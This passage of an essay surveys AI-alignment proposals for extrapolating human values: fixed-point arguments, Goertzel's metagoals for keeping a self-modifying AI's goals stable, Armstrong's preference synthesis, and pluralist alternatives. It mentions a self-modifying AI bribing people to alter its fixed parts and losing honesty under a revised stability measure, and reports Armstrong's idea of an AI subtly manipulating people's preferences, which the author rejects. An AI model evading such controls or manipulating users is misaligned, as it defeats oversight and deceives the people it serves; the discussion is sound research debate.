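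A contraction guarantees a single equilibrium, but not that the equilibrium is right. If a programmer typed 0.02 instead of 0.2 in the averaging rule, everyone would end with a weight of 0.04 on culture, however much they cared about it before. The most reliable contraction would replace every weight with 0.4 in a single round. It would always converge, but the result would reflect nothing about the woman. For the result to be hers, it has to depend at least partly on where she starts.

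### Keeping a changing system's goals stable

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel applies fixed-point theorems to a related problem. He wants an AI to be able to rebuild its own software and hardware in ways its designers didn't foresee, while its main goals stay the same or change only gradually.

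Goertzel doubts that designers can do this by making part of the system unchangeable. The adaptable parts would often get around the fixed ones, and the AI could ask or bribe somebody to alter them. Having a second AI guard the first only helps if the guardian has good motives. He would instead give the system a metagoal, a goal about how to manage its other goals, and build it into the way the system thinks about itself.

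Goertzel describes the system by how likely it is to be in each possible state over some period. Its self-modification is a rule that turns one set of probabilities into the next. If this rule is a contraction, the probabilities approach a single equilibrium. The metagoal is supposed to steer the system towards an equilibrium in which its goals are also stable.

That last requirement is necessary because stable probabilities don't imply stable goals. Suppose a coin toss in each round decides whether a weight x becomes x/2 or x/2 + 1/2. Wherever the weight starts, it eventually becomes about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but it never settles on a value.

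In the simplest version, the metagoal and the measure of how far the goals have moved both stay fixed. In more ambitious versions, the metagoal can change gradually, and the measure can change with it. The choice of measure matters because a system could lose its honesty and still count as stable if the measure gave honesty little weight. A system that could revise its measure might come to use one like that.

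For gradual change, Goertzel also uses a theorem by Juliusz Schauder, which extends Brouwer's to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The rule must be continuous on a suitable space, but it doesn't have to be a contraction. Like Brouwer's theorem, Schauder's doesn't provide a general way to find a fixed point. Goertzel therefore relies on approximate versions, in which a computer searches an increasingly fine grid for a point that the rule moves by less than some small amount. Such a point may be far from any actual fixed point. If each round raised a weight by 0.001 until it reached 1, every weight would move so little that it could pass this test, although the only fixed point is 1.

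The argument assumes that self-modification brings different versions of the system closer together, at least on average. That is a strong assumption for a mind that can redesign itself, since one new idea could send two similar versions in opposite directions. Goertzel calls his proofs rough sketches and says the problem has no fully general and realistic solution. He compares stable goals to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments support one another, and sees CEV as an extension of it. He adds that neither idea is precise enough to give more than high-level motivation.

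His method suits a designer who already has good goals and wants an AI to keep them. Extrapolation has to find the goals first, and if it gets them wrong, a metagoal of stability would preserve the error.

### Whether several equilibria are a problem

Extrapolation may not need a unique result. In the comments on *The self-unalignment problem*, which models a person as parts with conflicting goals, Charlie Steiner said he had come to accept multiple fixed points. Since there are many ways to describe a human as having preferences, he found it "wild to expect otherwise". He thought any process with a unique fixed point must bias the result somewhere. The averaging rule does this with its fixed figure of 0.4. Steiner thought many of the fixed points would be good, and that people need only a process they can trust by their own standards.

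Kulveit replied that he feared people would end up somewhere bad if they didn't understand the process they had set up, which wasn't exactly a worry about the number of fixed points. He would expect reasonable results from putting humans in a box to think about the problem for thousands of years, because we have some understanding of how humans deliberate. But he would not trust a series of increasingly powerful language models that deliberated for just as long and decided how to train their successors. Steiner said this was fair enough.

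Steiner and Armstrong seem to have disagreed less than it first appeared. Steiner's standard of trust rules out a process that nobody understands, but Armstrong's argument makes it harder to be sure even about the humans in the box. If the group dropped a value in its first century, its members could still agree with each other from then on, and we would need some way to notice the loss.

### Building on a person's own meta-preferences

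Armstrong later proposed a way to construct a person's preferences without a long extrapolation. The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers what people want from their behaviour. The AI does most of the inferring, but humans have to supply the right assumptions.

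Armstrong's method starts with a person's many small judgments that one thing is better than another, or that some action was a mistake. He includes judgments the person would make in ordinary hypothetical situations, such as wanting sushi if they walked past a restaurant. He excludes judgments that would require drugs or brain surgery, since people will endorse almost anything under enough pressure. He also doesn't directly count the preferences a person would have under CEV's conditions, which he considers too far from ordinary life. But he does count a person's present wish to have preferences more like those.

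As *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises the method, the AI sorts these preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, so a person's meta-preferences can change how the AI combines his ordinary ones. The result is a utility function, which Armstrong wants because it is easier to apply to new situations and less likely to change when people start modifying themselves.

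Meta-preferences can also refer to themselves. A wish for a simple morality could keep strengthening itself because the wish is simple, while a wish for complex values could undermine itself because it is simple too. To prevent such loops, Armstrong starts with a default method and lets meta-preferences modify it only in specified ways.

The default method adds up some preferences by strength. For others, it uses something close to the minimum, so the least satisfied preference matters most. Suppose one plan scores 10 for culture and 0 for freedom, and another scores 4 for each. Addition favors the first plan by 10 to 8, but the minimum favors the second by 4 to 0. This partly answers Armstrong's 2015 worry, because abandoning a value no longer makes the problem easier.

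Armstrong aims for an adequate result rather than the best one, which he doubts exists. Different starting points may lead to different results, but he hopes all of them will be acceptable. A commenter pointed out that once designers have chosen a method and a model of the person, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was why he talked about synthesising preferences rather than learning them. Synthesising them means giving up Enoch's idea that a good procedure is like an accurate watch.

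The person might also reject the finished utility function. Armstrong expects many people to insist that no machine will tell them what they want, and then to describe preferences slightly different from the machine's answer. Like the man with the banana, they might object to any answer. Armstrong suggested that if we were confident the result was safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. Another commenter thought it better to let people change the result and learn from their mistakes, since they would trust the AI even less if they discovered the manipulation. That seems right, because if an AI has to manipulate someone into accepting its account of his preferences, his acceptance is no evidence that the account is correct.

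Wei Dai's more basic objection was that many people have terrible meta-preferences, which Armstrong's method would use to settle everything else. Dai would worry less about someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill. But MacAskill tries to work out his values by doing philosophy, so an AI that followed his meta-preferences would have to learn to do philosophy too, and nobody knows how to teach it that.

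Dai also thought the method assumed that there are no moral facts beyond people's preferences. If a true moral theory had few supporters, a synthesis of preferences would give it little influence over the future. Because Armstrong's utility functions are meant to be stable, the mistake could last. Dai hoped that people would eventually find a method for philosophy that seemed clearly right to most careful thinkers, as they had for mathematics and science. Failing that, he wanted enough global coordination to keep competition from forcing people to lock in their values early.

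Armstrong replied that he would give less weight to bad meta-preferences, and that he would defer to a moral theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it. But "bad" can't just mean bad according to the person, who may fully approve of his own meta-preferences. Another commenter made the good point to Dai that someone must eventually hand over control to a method specified in advance. Waiting for better philosophy can improve that method, but people will still have to judge whether it is good enough by the standards they have at the time.

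### Doing without an endpoint

All these proposals look for a final set of values, even if they accept that there could have been others. In the discussion of Armstrong's 2015 post, Kaj Sotala suggested that it might be better to give up this search and ask what we want the process of value change to look like. If values are adaptations to people's surroundings, they will keep changing as long as the surroundings do, and no society has yet reached a final set. He thought that the habit of describing people with utility functions had made a fixed endpoint seem natural.

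Goertzel's gradual goal change is one possible answer. Another commenter suggested that events shouldn't move faster than people's valuations of them, so that a society more or less gets what it wants at each stage while turning into something else. But limiting the speed of change doesn't limit how far values can eventually drift. If the weight on freedom started at 0.5 and fell by 0.01 a year, no single year's change would seem alarming, but the weight would reach zero in fifty years.

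Other writers reject the expectation of agreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues contrast their view with one they associate with CEV, on which people disagree only because they haven't discovered the goal that their better selves would share. They think societies work because they have ways of managing conflicts that no argument can remove. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls the expectation of agreement the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and develops an approach to AI safety that treats disagreement as permanent.

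Both works are about disagreement between people, but a person can manage inner conflict in a similar way. Leibo and colleagues observe that people behave differently with friends, with family and at the office. The woman with a work self and a family self might let each govern its own part of the day and never decide which represents her.

Two papers from 2026 extend the case against a single target. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* argues that human values don't define a unique, static goal for AI, and that even after someone chooses a goal, human behaviour is incomplete evidence of it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defends inconsistency. People eat freely when they are hungry and remember their diets when they are not. According to the paper, such conflicting values help organisms cope with very different circumstances, and each stops the others from going to extremes.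 An extrapolation that removed the conflict might then remove something useful. This is plausible for hunger and dieting, but a trait's evolutionary usefulness is weak evidence that a person would want to keep it, since Fred's hatred may have been useful too.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI to support human flourishing without assuming that flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. They let users and communities choose the AI's aims. A user could, for example, authorise it to help bring his immediate actions into line with his higher-order goals. They distinguish guidance the user has consented to from goals that somebody else imposes. But if the user is divided, the consent may come from only one side of him. The smoker would authorise such help in the evening and might withdraw his consent in the morning, so the designer would again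 have to decide which of his decisions to follow.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, add a fixed minimum set of requirements. They want AI to aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to adapt to different values only within those limits. Like Yudkowsky, they favor people's aspirations over their choices in the moment. But they test each requirement against something other than approval. For example, accuracy depends on the facts, and honesty depends on whether the AI's statements match its own estimates. The requirements themselves therefore avoid Armstrong's problem, and the honesty requirement would probably forbid the subtle manipulation he considered.

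The fixed minimum does not resolve most inner conflicts. Kazeev and Phan judge an AI's competence by how well it serves the user's goal, and when the goal itself is in dispute, they treat the choice as a legitimate tradeoff between values. An AI could be accurate, honest and lawful whether it helped the woman work 12 evening hours a week or none.

For many conflicts, that is good enough. She can work late this month, spend more time at home the next, and keep revising the arrangement as she changes. But some choices can't be revised this way. If she has a child, that decision will last through many later changes in what she wants, and if she waits for those changes, she may no longer be able to have one. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale. In reply to Sotala's suggestion, one commenter wrote that if a single AI were going to impose some set of values on the whole future, people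 would have to make sure those values were at least acceptable, even if no ideal set existed.
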